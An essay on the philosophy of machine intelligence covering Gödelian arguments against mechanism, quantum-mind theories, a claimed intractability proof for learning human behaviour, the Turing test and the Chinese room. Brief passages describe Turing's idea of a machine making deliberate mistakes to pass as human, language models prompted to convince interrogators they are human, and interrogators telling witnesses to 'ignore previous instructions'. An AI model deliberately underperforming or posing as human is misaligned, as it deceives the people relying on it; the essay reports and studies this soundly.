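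Penrose uses a version of Gödel's theorem about computer programs, which the logician Solomon Feferman restates in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). Suppose that a program A is meant to recognise computations that never stop. Given two numbers q and n, it should halt only if program number q runs forever on input n. Another program takes any number n and runs A on the pair (n, n). Let k be this program's number. If A halted on (k, k), program k would halt on input k, and A would have made a mistake. So if A makes no mistakes, it never halts on (k, k). Program k therefore runs forever on input k, and A fails to recognise that it does.

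### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from the theorem that minds are not machines:

1. Suppose that a machine can do everything my mind can do.
2. The machine has finitely many parts and follows definite rules, so the statements of arithmetic that it can produce as true are those that some formal system F proves.
3. F is consistent and contains arithmetic, so it does not prove G(F), and the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
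4. I can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
5. So I can do something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

An engineer could add G(F) to the machine's axioms, or add a rule that keeps supplying such sentences forever. Lucas replied that the improved machine corresponds to a new system with its own Gödel sentence, which a mind can again see to be true. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name a definite machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

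Turing had considered this "mathematical objection" in 1950. He answered that people also get things wrong, and that beating one machine is only a "petty triumph", since nobody could beat all machines at once. Lucas replied that he was arguing that minds differ from machines, not that they are superior, and that a single difference is enough. Turing's point about error is harder to dismiss, because Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. Lucas held that people contradict themselves by mistake and correct the contradictions they notice, and that a machine that corrected itself in the same way would still be subject to the theorem.

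A machine that can revise its answers may finally settle on a set of answers that no formal system could produce. Suppose a program has to say which computations run forever. It starts by answering "forever" for all of them, watches each computation, and changes its answer if the computation stops. It is eventually right about each one, which no formal system can achieve. But there is no general way to tell which of its "forever" answers are final, and people who revise their beliefs are in much the same position.

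### Knowing that a system is consistent

Step 4 is the disputed one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. As Feferman states, standard arithmetic alone proves this conditional, so any system that contains standard arithmetic, including F, proves it too. The mathematician gets further than F only by knowing that F is consistent, and has to learn this by some means other than Gödel's reasoning.

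For some simple systems, nobody can yet see that the Gödel sentence is true. Suppose we add Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, to standard arithmetic as an axiom. Assuming that arithmetic itself is sound, the enlarged system is consistent if the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, arithmetic can prove this by calculation, and the system contradicts itself. Nobody can therefore see that this system's Gödel sentence is true without first settling Goldbach's conjecture. If Lucas's opponent named a machine based on this system, Lucas could not yet show that its Gödel sentence is true.

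Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a system that captured everything a person can prove might be as complex as the brain itself, and that people have no reason to think they could determine its consistency by examining it. If people are such systems, they should expect to be unable to see that their own Gödel sentences are true.

Lucas accepted that there is no absolute proof that a given machine is consistent. But he thought a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, because thought would be impossible without that assumption. This confidence helps his argument only if the mind also knows that F describes it. A machine could also treat its own consistency as a well-supported assumption without counting it as proved. Informal confidence has also been wrong before. Lucas himself recalls that naive set theory was deeply embedded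 in common sense, yet turned out to be inconsistent.

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, which Feferman quotes, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems. A Diophantine problem asks whether an equation has solutions in whole numbers, and it is absolutely unsolvable if no proof that humans could conceive would settle it. Lucas needs to rule out the second possibility, which the theorem does not do.

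### Penrose's arguments

Penrose defended a more careful version in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and again in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994):

1. Suppose that mathematicians establish truths by an algorithm F that they could know to be sound, meaning that it yields only truths.
2. They could then know that G(F) is true.
3. F does not yield G(F), so F is not the whole of their method.
4. Mathematicians understand why their methods work, so if they used an algorithm, they could know it to be sound.
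5. So they do not use an algorithm.

Chalmers accepts the reasoning up to step 3 and rejects step 4. A simulation of a brain need not contain an explicit list of axioms and rules. Logicians can always construct a list that gives the same results, but its rules may be as hard to understand as the brain itself. Mathematicians can follow every line of a proof without understanding how their brains found it.

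Penrose (1996), in a reply to his critics, said he meant the methods that mathematicians share, not a private algorithm in one person's head. He also thought it very unlikely that evolution would produce a sound but unfathomable algorithm, because it would have to deal correctly with subtle questions about infinite sets, which made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He suggested that natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding. That is plausible, but such a capacity, computational or not, could produce mathematics as a by-product.

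He also argued that engineers who built a mathematical robot would know the procedures that produced it and could use them to construct the robot's formal system. Today's engineers know how they trained their language models and can list every weight, but they still cannot tell from this whether a model's mathematical answers are consistent.

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which nobody can answer just by pointing out that F is too complex to inspect:

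1. Suppose that F captures every method of proof open to me, or "I am F" for short.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with "I am F" as an extra assumption.
3. So G(F′) is true.
4. F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just established G(F′) by my own methods and the assumption "I am F", which is all that F′ contains.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers considered this much more interesting than the earlier arguments. He came to believe that the mistake is in step 2, the certainty that one's own methods are sound, and he credits Daryl McCullough with suggesting the central idea. The sentence "I do not believe this sentence" shows the problem. If I believed it, I would believe something false. I am certain that I am sound, so I conclude that I do not believe it. But that is what the sentence states, so now I do believe it, and I have contradicted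 myself. Nothing in this reasoning depends on my being a computer, so denying that I am one does not remove the contradiction. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

Penrose answered that the problem arises only if the reasoner may assert any sentence. His argument needs only statements that a particular computation never stops, and "I do not believe this sentence" is not one of them. He described an imaginary reasoner that asserts all the true statements of this kind and no false ones, and that can trust itself without contradiction. The theorem about programs shows that no computer could be this reasoner.

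The restriction also doesn't stop a computer from using Penrose's argument. Suppose a computer is running F and is certain of its own soundness. It can go through the same six steps, because G(F′) means that a search for a certain proof never ends and so belongs to the permitted class. The computer will wrongly conclude that it is not F. So when a mathematician reaches the same conclusion from the certainty Penrose grants, that is no evidence that the mathematician is not a computer.

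Penrose warned that if human mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse too. But scientists can rely on arithmetic without being certain that it will never yield a contradiction. Penrose also stressed that he was describing an ideal against which mathematicians measure and correct their errors. He conceded that it might seem "not unreasonable" for real mathematicians to be entirely computational even if that ideal is not, though he then asked how they could strive for such an ideal. A machine would only have to match real mathematicians to reach human-level intelligence in mathematics.

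### Mathematics by machine

Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he thought Penrose's argument did nothing to support that view. He noted that nobody finds theorems by generating every possible proof until one works. Mathematicians combine insight with rules of thumb, and he believed that machines could not share the understanding this takes. That belief is partly about performance, and there is now evidence on it. In 2024 AlphaProof, a program from Google DeepMind, solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems in ordinary prose, and people had to check those proofs for errors. Even when a computer checks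 a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what was intended.

These results do not refute Lucas, who allowed that a machine might do nearly everything better than a human mind. Every Lean proof is a proof in a formal system and so lies within Gödel's limit. But the limit may matter little in practice. According to Feferman, all the mathematics science uses appears to fit into a formal system whose consistency follows from that of standard arithmetic.

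### Quantum processes in neurons

Penrose infers from his arguments that the brain uses physics no computer can simulate, so the known quantum effects would not be enough. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, and a measurement leaves it in one of them, apparently at random. Penrose proposes that superpositions also collapse to a single state without measurement, for reasons connected with gravity, and that no algorithm can compute which state results. He admits that nobody has yet discovered the physical theory he needs. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that these collapses occur in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape, and that they alter the strength of connections between neurons.

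This could happen only if a superposition survived long enough in a warm, wet brain. Particles that bounce off an object or feel its electric charge carry away information about where it is, and this destroys the superposition, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long it would take in a microtubule. In the notation of his critics, his formula for the time is

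τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s)

Here a is the distance to the nearest ion, m is the ion's mass and T is the temperature. N is the number of elementary charges q in superposition, s is the distance between their alternative positions, and ε₀ and k are physical constants. With about a thousand charges and s equal to 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, the superposition lasts about 10^−13 seconds, while thought and speech take between a hundredth of a second and a second. A superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would involve about a million ions and last about 10^−20 seconds.

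Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, agree that superpositions of firing neurons are unlikely, but reply that Tegmark analysed the wrong model of microtubules. In the Penrose-Hameroff theory, the superposed positions are only about the width of an atomic nucleus apart, roughly seven orders of magnitude less than Tegmark assumed. With this and other corrections, they calculate that the superpositions last 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds. This rises to 10^−2 to 10^−1 seconds if they assume that a protein gel around the microtubules keeps the nearby water ordered. The theory needs superpositions that last milliseconds or longer, so it depends heavily on the ordered water. They also object that in Tegmark's formula warmth prolongs the superposition, when it should shorten its duration. *Quantum Models of Mind* claims that this objection rests on a mistake about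 temperature.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from anaesthesia. Rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules are harder to anaesthetise, and *Quantum theories of consciousness* reports that a further study broadly replicated this. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, counts such findings in favour of the theory. The findings suggest that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but that part could be entirely classical. The theory also predicts that stronger anaesthetics dampen quantum oscillations more, but so far only computer models have shown this. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds no experiment demonstrating quantum processing by microtubules in a living organism. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes measuring whether anaesthetics weaken the fluorescence of microtubules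 in proportion to the dose. A positive result would support a quantum theory of consciousness, but would not show that brains do anything uncomputable.

Even if Lucas's argument were sound, it would not rule out building an artificial system with human-level intelligence. Chalmers later pointed out that if brains did use an uncomputable process, engineers might still build devices that use it too. Lucas himself allowed for artificial minds. By "machine" he meant something whose operation follows from its parts and their rules. He thought a very complicated system of "valves and relays" might stop being predictable in this way and answer the Gödel question correctly. In his terms, its makers would then have created a mind that only looked like a machine.

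## A claimed proof that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thought may be a form of computation, whereas Penrose believes that brains do something no algorithm can do. But they claim to prove that engineers cannot recreate human thought by training a program on human behaviour, because the training would take an astronomical amount of time and data. Landgrebe and Smith argue instead that nobody can model complex systems adequately, however much time and data they have.

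### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. If the number of steps grows exponentially, for example as 2ⁿ, each extra bit of input doubles it. The table gives the times for a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

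| Input size n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware hardly helps when the time needed grows exponentially. In the time one computer needs for n = 50, a computer a thousand times faster only gets to n = 60.

Van Rooij and colleagues use "intractable" to mean NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", such as whether a sudoku has a solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem also depends on this belief. If they are right, no method solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every input,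 though many inputs may be easy.

### The learning problem

The theorem is called the Ingenia theorem after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can draw any number of samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, such as a chess position with a move. The data contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The formal task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, that satisfies

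Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must exceed that rate. Dr. Ingenia only has to find such an A with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) must be non-negligible, meaning that for large n they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d.

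This standard is very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a human might show 10 of them, so a random choice is human-like 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a program passes if it behaves like a human 1.01% of the time. If δ(n) is 1/n, Dr. Ingenia may also fail to produce such a program in 99 attempts out of 100. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if even this task is intractable, real engineers, who have messy data and higher ambitions, must face a problem at least as hard.

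### The proof

The proof is a reduction: it shows that anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could quickly solve another problem that is already known to be hard. That other problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It provides samples of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a length limit k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program no longer than k predicts y from x every time.
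2. No program of that length predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to say which case holds. The advantage over guessing in case 2 is minute. If c is 1/2 and n is 10,000, it is about 10^−30, whereas a non-negligible margin of 1/n² would be 10^−8. A result Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 implies that the problem is intractable, even though one case allows perfect prediction and the other allows almost nothing better than coin-flipping. A perfect program may exist without any quick way to find it, and until someone finds it, the data may look just like case 2.

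The reduction then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M on the samples to obtain a program.
4. Test the program on fresh samples and count its correct answers.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, because M may succeed only occasionally, and keep the best program.
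6. If that program clearly beats 50%, answer "case 1". Otherwise answer "case 2".

In case 1, at least one run of M will almost certainly find a program that beats chance. For example, if each run has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. In case 2, no program short enough to qualify can beat chance noticeably. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

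The limit on length is essential because, in case 2, a program longer than k might predict y well, for instance by storing answers in a table. A learner free to write longer programs therefore could not be used to tell which case holds.

### What the authors infer about AI

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that it is false to claim AGI will inevitably arrive. They argue that claiming a search is bound to succeed in practice requires a tractable procedure that provably finds the target, and that the theorem rules out such a procedure. They consider it astronomically unlikely that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind. They call the systems that do get built "decoys", which look human in lenient tests but fail rigorous ones.

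They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could tractably model each capacity and tractably join the models, they would have a tractable way to model the whole, which contradicts the theorem. This extension depends on how well the theorem applies to human behaviour.

The evidence for decoys is weaker than it looks. Van Rooij and colleagues cite failures from studies in 2022 and 2023, which ordinary flaws in training would explain equally well. They also claim that existing systems miss even the low bar in the theorem. But current language models routinely write sensible replies to letters, and almost no random string of fifty words would be a sensible reply, so the models beat chance by an enormous factor on this task. Success at a fixed n cannot refute a theorem about what happens as n grows, but the theorem does not give a value of n at which failure must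 begin.

### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues' proof does not support their main claim. He points out that they use D in two senses. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour in various situations, but in the proof it can be any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. The reduction gives M the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not resemble anything people do. A method that learned well from human data might fail on those data, in which case steps 3 to 6 would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

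Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work if M has to learn from every such distribution. But the problem is then the general one of learning a function from examples, so AI-by-Learning is the wrong name for it. Computer scientists have long known that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. Cryptographic hash functions, for example, scramble data by a fixed recipe designed so that nobody can work backwards from the result. Human behaviour is far more regular. Chess players make legal moves, speakers mostly follow a grammar, and the scenes people react to contain objects and edges.

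The proof also uses nothing specific to people. In Guerzhoy's example, the situations are photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and the behaviours are the labels. The same proof would then show that learning to label ImageNet is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. A simpler example from Guerzhoy avoids the objection that the network succeeded only on one fixed collection. The task is to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A short program can do this for pictures of any size, and learning the rule from examples is tractable.

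He compares the mistake to one about logic puzzles. In a satisfiability puzzle, or SAT, the task is to work out whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. One condition for a party might be "Ann comes, or Ben stays away, or Cleo comes". SAT is NP-hard, but puzzles whose conditions have at most two parts, known as 2-SAT, are easy. "Ann comes or Ben comes", for example, means that if Ann stays away, Ben comes, and a computer can quickly follow chains of such consequences to find out whether all the conditions can hold. Someone who called a particular puzzle intractable because SAT is NP-hard would first have to show that it was not one of the easy ones. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions, and they have not done so.

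The same gap undermines their claim to a lower bound on how hard the real problem is. Perfect data and a low pass mark make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than an engineer's, but having to cope with every distribution may make it much harder.

### Inductive bias

Any learner that goes beyond its examples needs some expectation about unseen cases, called its inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no bias is best for all problems. Suppose a picture has ten pixels, each black or white, so that there are 1,024 possible pictures, and a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no label for 1,000 of them. The other 24 can be labelled in about 17 million ways. If all of these are equally likely, every learner will get 12 of the 24 right on average.

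Real problems are not spread evenly over all the possibilities, so a suitable bias helps. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture. That bias suits photographs, because an ear looks much the same in the left corner as in the right, but it would be useless for random dots.

Guerzhoy notes that a good model exists for any particular computable function. In the extreme case, a learning method could ignore its data and print a program that behaves like a human. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that such a program exists. If it fits within the length limit, this method solves AI-by-Learning for human behaviour almost instantly, although an engineer could not use it without already having the program. Tractability depends on whether a fast method exists, even if nobody has found it, so the proven hardness comes from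 requiring one method to handle every distribution. The theorem does not address how hard it would be to discover a good bias for human behaviour.

Evolution gave children a suitable bias for learning human behaviour. Guerzhoy allows that people may never find a good bias for AGI, but he knows of no proof that finding one is mathematically impossible.

### Attempts to repair the proof

The proof restricts D to distributions that can be sampled efficiently. According to Guerzhoy, the paper and its first author imply that this restriction is significant. If human thought is an efficient computation, human behaviour belongs to this class. But the class also contains hash functions and streams of ungrammatical nonsense, so belonging to it does not make human behaviour hard to learn. A proof that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary would fill this gap in the argument, and Guerzhoy says he would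 find such a proof highly interesting.

A later article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the conclusion and stresses that human capacities such as reasoning and planning can handle an unbounded range of situations. But an unbounded range can still have a simple structure. For example, there are infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, and the addition method taught in primary school works for all of them.

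Guerzhoy also considers whether the proof could be repaired by appealing to people's ability to follow algorithms. A person can compute a hash function with pen and paper, so some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as the worst distributions. He doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is small. If they write down the intermediate steps and the training data include them, learning may become much easier, and the data may even contain computer code for the same algorithm. If the data omit the steps, the problem may become unnatural. For example, neither a machine nor a human onlooker could learn to predict messages encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret random key used only once.

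Even a successful repair of this kind would prove less than the original claim. The pass mark in AI-by-Learning applies to average performance over all situations, so a program could fail completely on a small unlearnable part and still pass easily. A defender of the repair would have to show that the unlearnable part matters for intelligence.

Guerzhoy adds that any proof would need a precise definition of "human-like". The formal problem counts a behaviour as correct only if a human might show it, so a chess program that plays better moves than any human would could score badly. Matching the range of human behaviour is a different goal from doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do. A machine can also learn from information other than samples of human behaviour, such as rewards or checked proofs, as AlphaProof did.

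The theorem does establish, on the usual assumption about NP, that no efficient method can learn from every source of data that an efficient program can generate, even when a short program could predict that data perfectly. More data and faster computers therefore cannot guarantee success unless the source has a structure that suits the learner. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. He states that he has "not proven the negation" of their claim, and that nobody has proved whether human behaviour has a structure that makes it tractable to learn.

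## Turing's test and Searle's Chinese room: what conversation shows about understanding

Guerzhoy asked for a precise definition of "human-like". Turing had offered a practical one in 1950, under which a machine's conversation is human-like if a questioner cannot tell it from a person's. A language model met this standard in a controlled experiment in 2025, yet philosophers still disagree about whether such models understand anything they write. Some doubt that machines can perform as well as people. Others accept that they can but deny that the machines understand their own words, or that they are conscious.

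### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered defining "machine" and "think" by how people normally use the words, but thought this would reduce the question to an opinion poll. He proposed a game instead. A man and a woman answer typed questions from another room, and an interrogator has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version most people now think of, a machine and a human both claim to be the human.

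Typed messages hide looks and voices but allow questions on almost any subject. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum 34,957 + 70,764. His imaginary witness takes 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Turing expected a machine to make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a human and lose the imitation game for that reason, so losing proves little about whether it can think. He predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

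### Turing on consciousness and originality

In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. He said people avoid this conclusion by adopting the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

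Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which shows whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it like a parrot. He imagined an examiner asking the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The author answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the author says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the author replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could consistently answer like this. He thought his question could be answered without explaining consciousness, which he didn't claim to have done.

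Ada Lovelace had raised a different objection in 1842. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had planned, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered that the Engine was a universal computer. If any digital machine can originate something, the Engine could have imitated that machine, given enough memory and speed. He answered the weaker claim that machines never surprise anyone by saying that they often surprised him. People do not see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it, so working them out can produce something new.

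Surprise is a low standard, since even a pocket calculator can surprise a user who expected a different answer. Machine learning is a better answer to Lovelace, because engineers program how a neural network adjusts its weights, but the trained network may do things that none of them would know how to program.

### An experiment with 1,023 games

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-player game with 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a human and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which one was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each. The software delayed the machines' messages to imitate reading, thinking and typing.

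The researchers gave every language model a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with background information such as recent news. In some games they added a persona. For games with Prolific workers, the persona was a shy 19-year-old who was interested in internet culture and video games, used some slang, left out full stops, mostly wrote fewer than five words at a time and did not pretend to know much. As a control, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If interrogators had been guessing, they would have chosen ELIZA as the human half the time.

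| System | Students chose it as the human | Prolific workers chose it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators would pick a perfect imitation of a human over a real human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona 73% of the time, so it matched their idea of a human better than the real humans did. They correctly identified GPT-4.5 without the persona only 64% of the time, below the 70% ceiling in Turing's forecast. But Prolific workers correctly identified ELIZA, a very simple program, only 73% of the time, so it missed that threshold by just three percentage points. Meeting Turing's threshold is therefore weak evidence of intelligence.

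The interrogators' questions weaken the result further. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. They were also more accurate than usual when they took ignorance as a sign that a witness was human, so a machine could do better by appearing ignorant. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is rather than directly testing its intelligence.

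They argue that tricks of style cannot fully explain the model's success, because it had to seem more human than a real person each time. This is not quite convincing, because an interrogator who judges by style can prefer a good imitation to a dull human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because they thought an AI would never be so rude.

The interrogators were also laypeople with little time and no reward for being right. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that there are many Turing-like tests rather than a single Turing test. A trusting person in a friendly chat may accept a machine as human when an expert would expose it by aggressive questioning. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert interrogators and payment for correct answers as the next steps.

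### The case that AGI has arrived

Chen and colleagues, who argue that AGI already exists, do not rely on five-minute chats alone. Their argument is an inference to the best explanation:

1. People judge that others are generally intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. The same standard should apply to machines.
3. Current language models converse fluently and perform at expert level in many fields.
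4. General intelligence is the best explanation of this performance.
5. So current language models are generally intelligent.

According to Johnson, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is literacy and ordinary conversation. The next includes olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several subjects and competent practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. They claim that the best models have reached the first two. In their view, general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or the ability to learn from as little data as a child does. They argue that it doesn't require a body either, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it.

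*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, drew several objections in its comments. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals, so the comparison with him does not show that a system with neither could be generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues had compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner thought this was too quick a reply to the view that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations.

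### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the same post, used an example published by Ned Block in 1981 to dispute the inference from good answers to intelligence. In the example, programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its answers are always sensible, but it only looks them up. Block concluded that the intelligence belongs to the programmers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often present this machine, known as "Blockhead", as a decisive objection to the test.

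Nobody could build the table. If ten different words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^100 sensible conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because the example shows that good answers do not guarantee intelligence. He is right that they don't, but we can still infer intelligence from good answers if it is the best explanation for them, and a table too large to build is not a serious alternative explanation.

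Maudlin's second argument does not depend on the look-up table. A shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer reliable once the shopper learns that someone has been making convincing imitations. Similarly, people know that language models did not grow up or go to school and that large teams of engineers built them, and they should take this into account. But knowing how the models are built also counts against the idea that they work like the look-up table, because a model's weights could store only a minute fraction of all sensible conversations. The model must construct most of its answers in some other way, and researchers can now examine how, as they have done with a small network called Othello-GPT.

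### Known mechanisms and moving definitions

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, when only people are. Engineers know that a language model works by statistical optimization of next-token prediction, and he thinks this explains its behaviour without appealing to understanding. He accepts that AGI may be possible, but would want evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

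A machine whose builders fully understood it could never meet that demand. A perfect emulation of a human brain would also fail once neuroscientists had worked out how neurons produce behaviour. An explanation in terms of small parts does not normally rule out one in terms of larger parts. For example, a chess program's moves follow from its electronics, but it's still true that the program took the bishop to avoid checkmate. "Next-token prediction" also describes what the network is trained to do, but not what it computes to do it. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that the field has no detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

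Critics also object that the definition shifts. Daniel Story, also writing on Daily Nous, noted that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics point to tasks that need a body, Chen and colleagues call the requirement anthropocentric, although their own definition refers to humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The word "almost" allows some exceptions, but Chen and colleagues don't say how many.

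Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes the opposite complaint in its title. The definition can also affect contracts. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle granted the machine a perfect performance and argued that it would still understand nothing. He was attacking the view he called strong AI, that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. His argument starts from an imaginary room:

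1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with Chinese texts and a rule book in English.
2. People outside pass in more Chinese characters. They are questions about a story, though he does not know this.
3. He compares the shapes with those in the book, copies out the characters that the rules specify and passes them back.
4. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's.
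5. He still does not understand a word of Chinese.
6. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle summed this up by saying that syntax, the rules for handling symbols by their shape, does not give the symbols semantics, or meaning. If people passed in questions in English, the man's answers would seem just as good to them as his Chinese ones, but he would understand the questions.

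The systems reply is that the man is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. But this assumes that he would be aware of any understanding inside him. He would give detailed answers to questions about the story in Chinese, yet know nothing about it when asked in English. Defenders of the systems reply conclude that two minds share one brain, which Searle found absurd.

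The Chinese room may also seem convincing because it is so small. A language model with 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion operations for each token. A man doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. Speed does not affect the logic of Searle's argument, but intuitions about a man with a rule book may be a poor guide to a process of that size.

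According to the robot reply, the room lacks contact with the world, and a robot that ran the program with a camera and limbs could come to understand its words. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) recounts Searle's answer that this already concedes that thinking is more than handling symbols. He added that the camera would only give the man in the room more symbols, and that the man would move the robot's limbs without knowing it. The concession matters only to someone who thinks a program is enough by itself, since anyone who thinks understanding requires both a program and the right connections to the world can accept it and still expect robots to understand.

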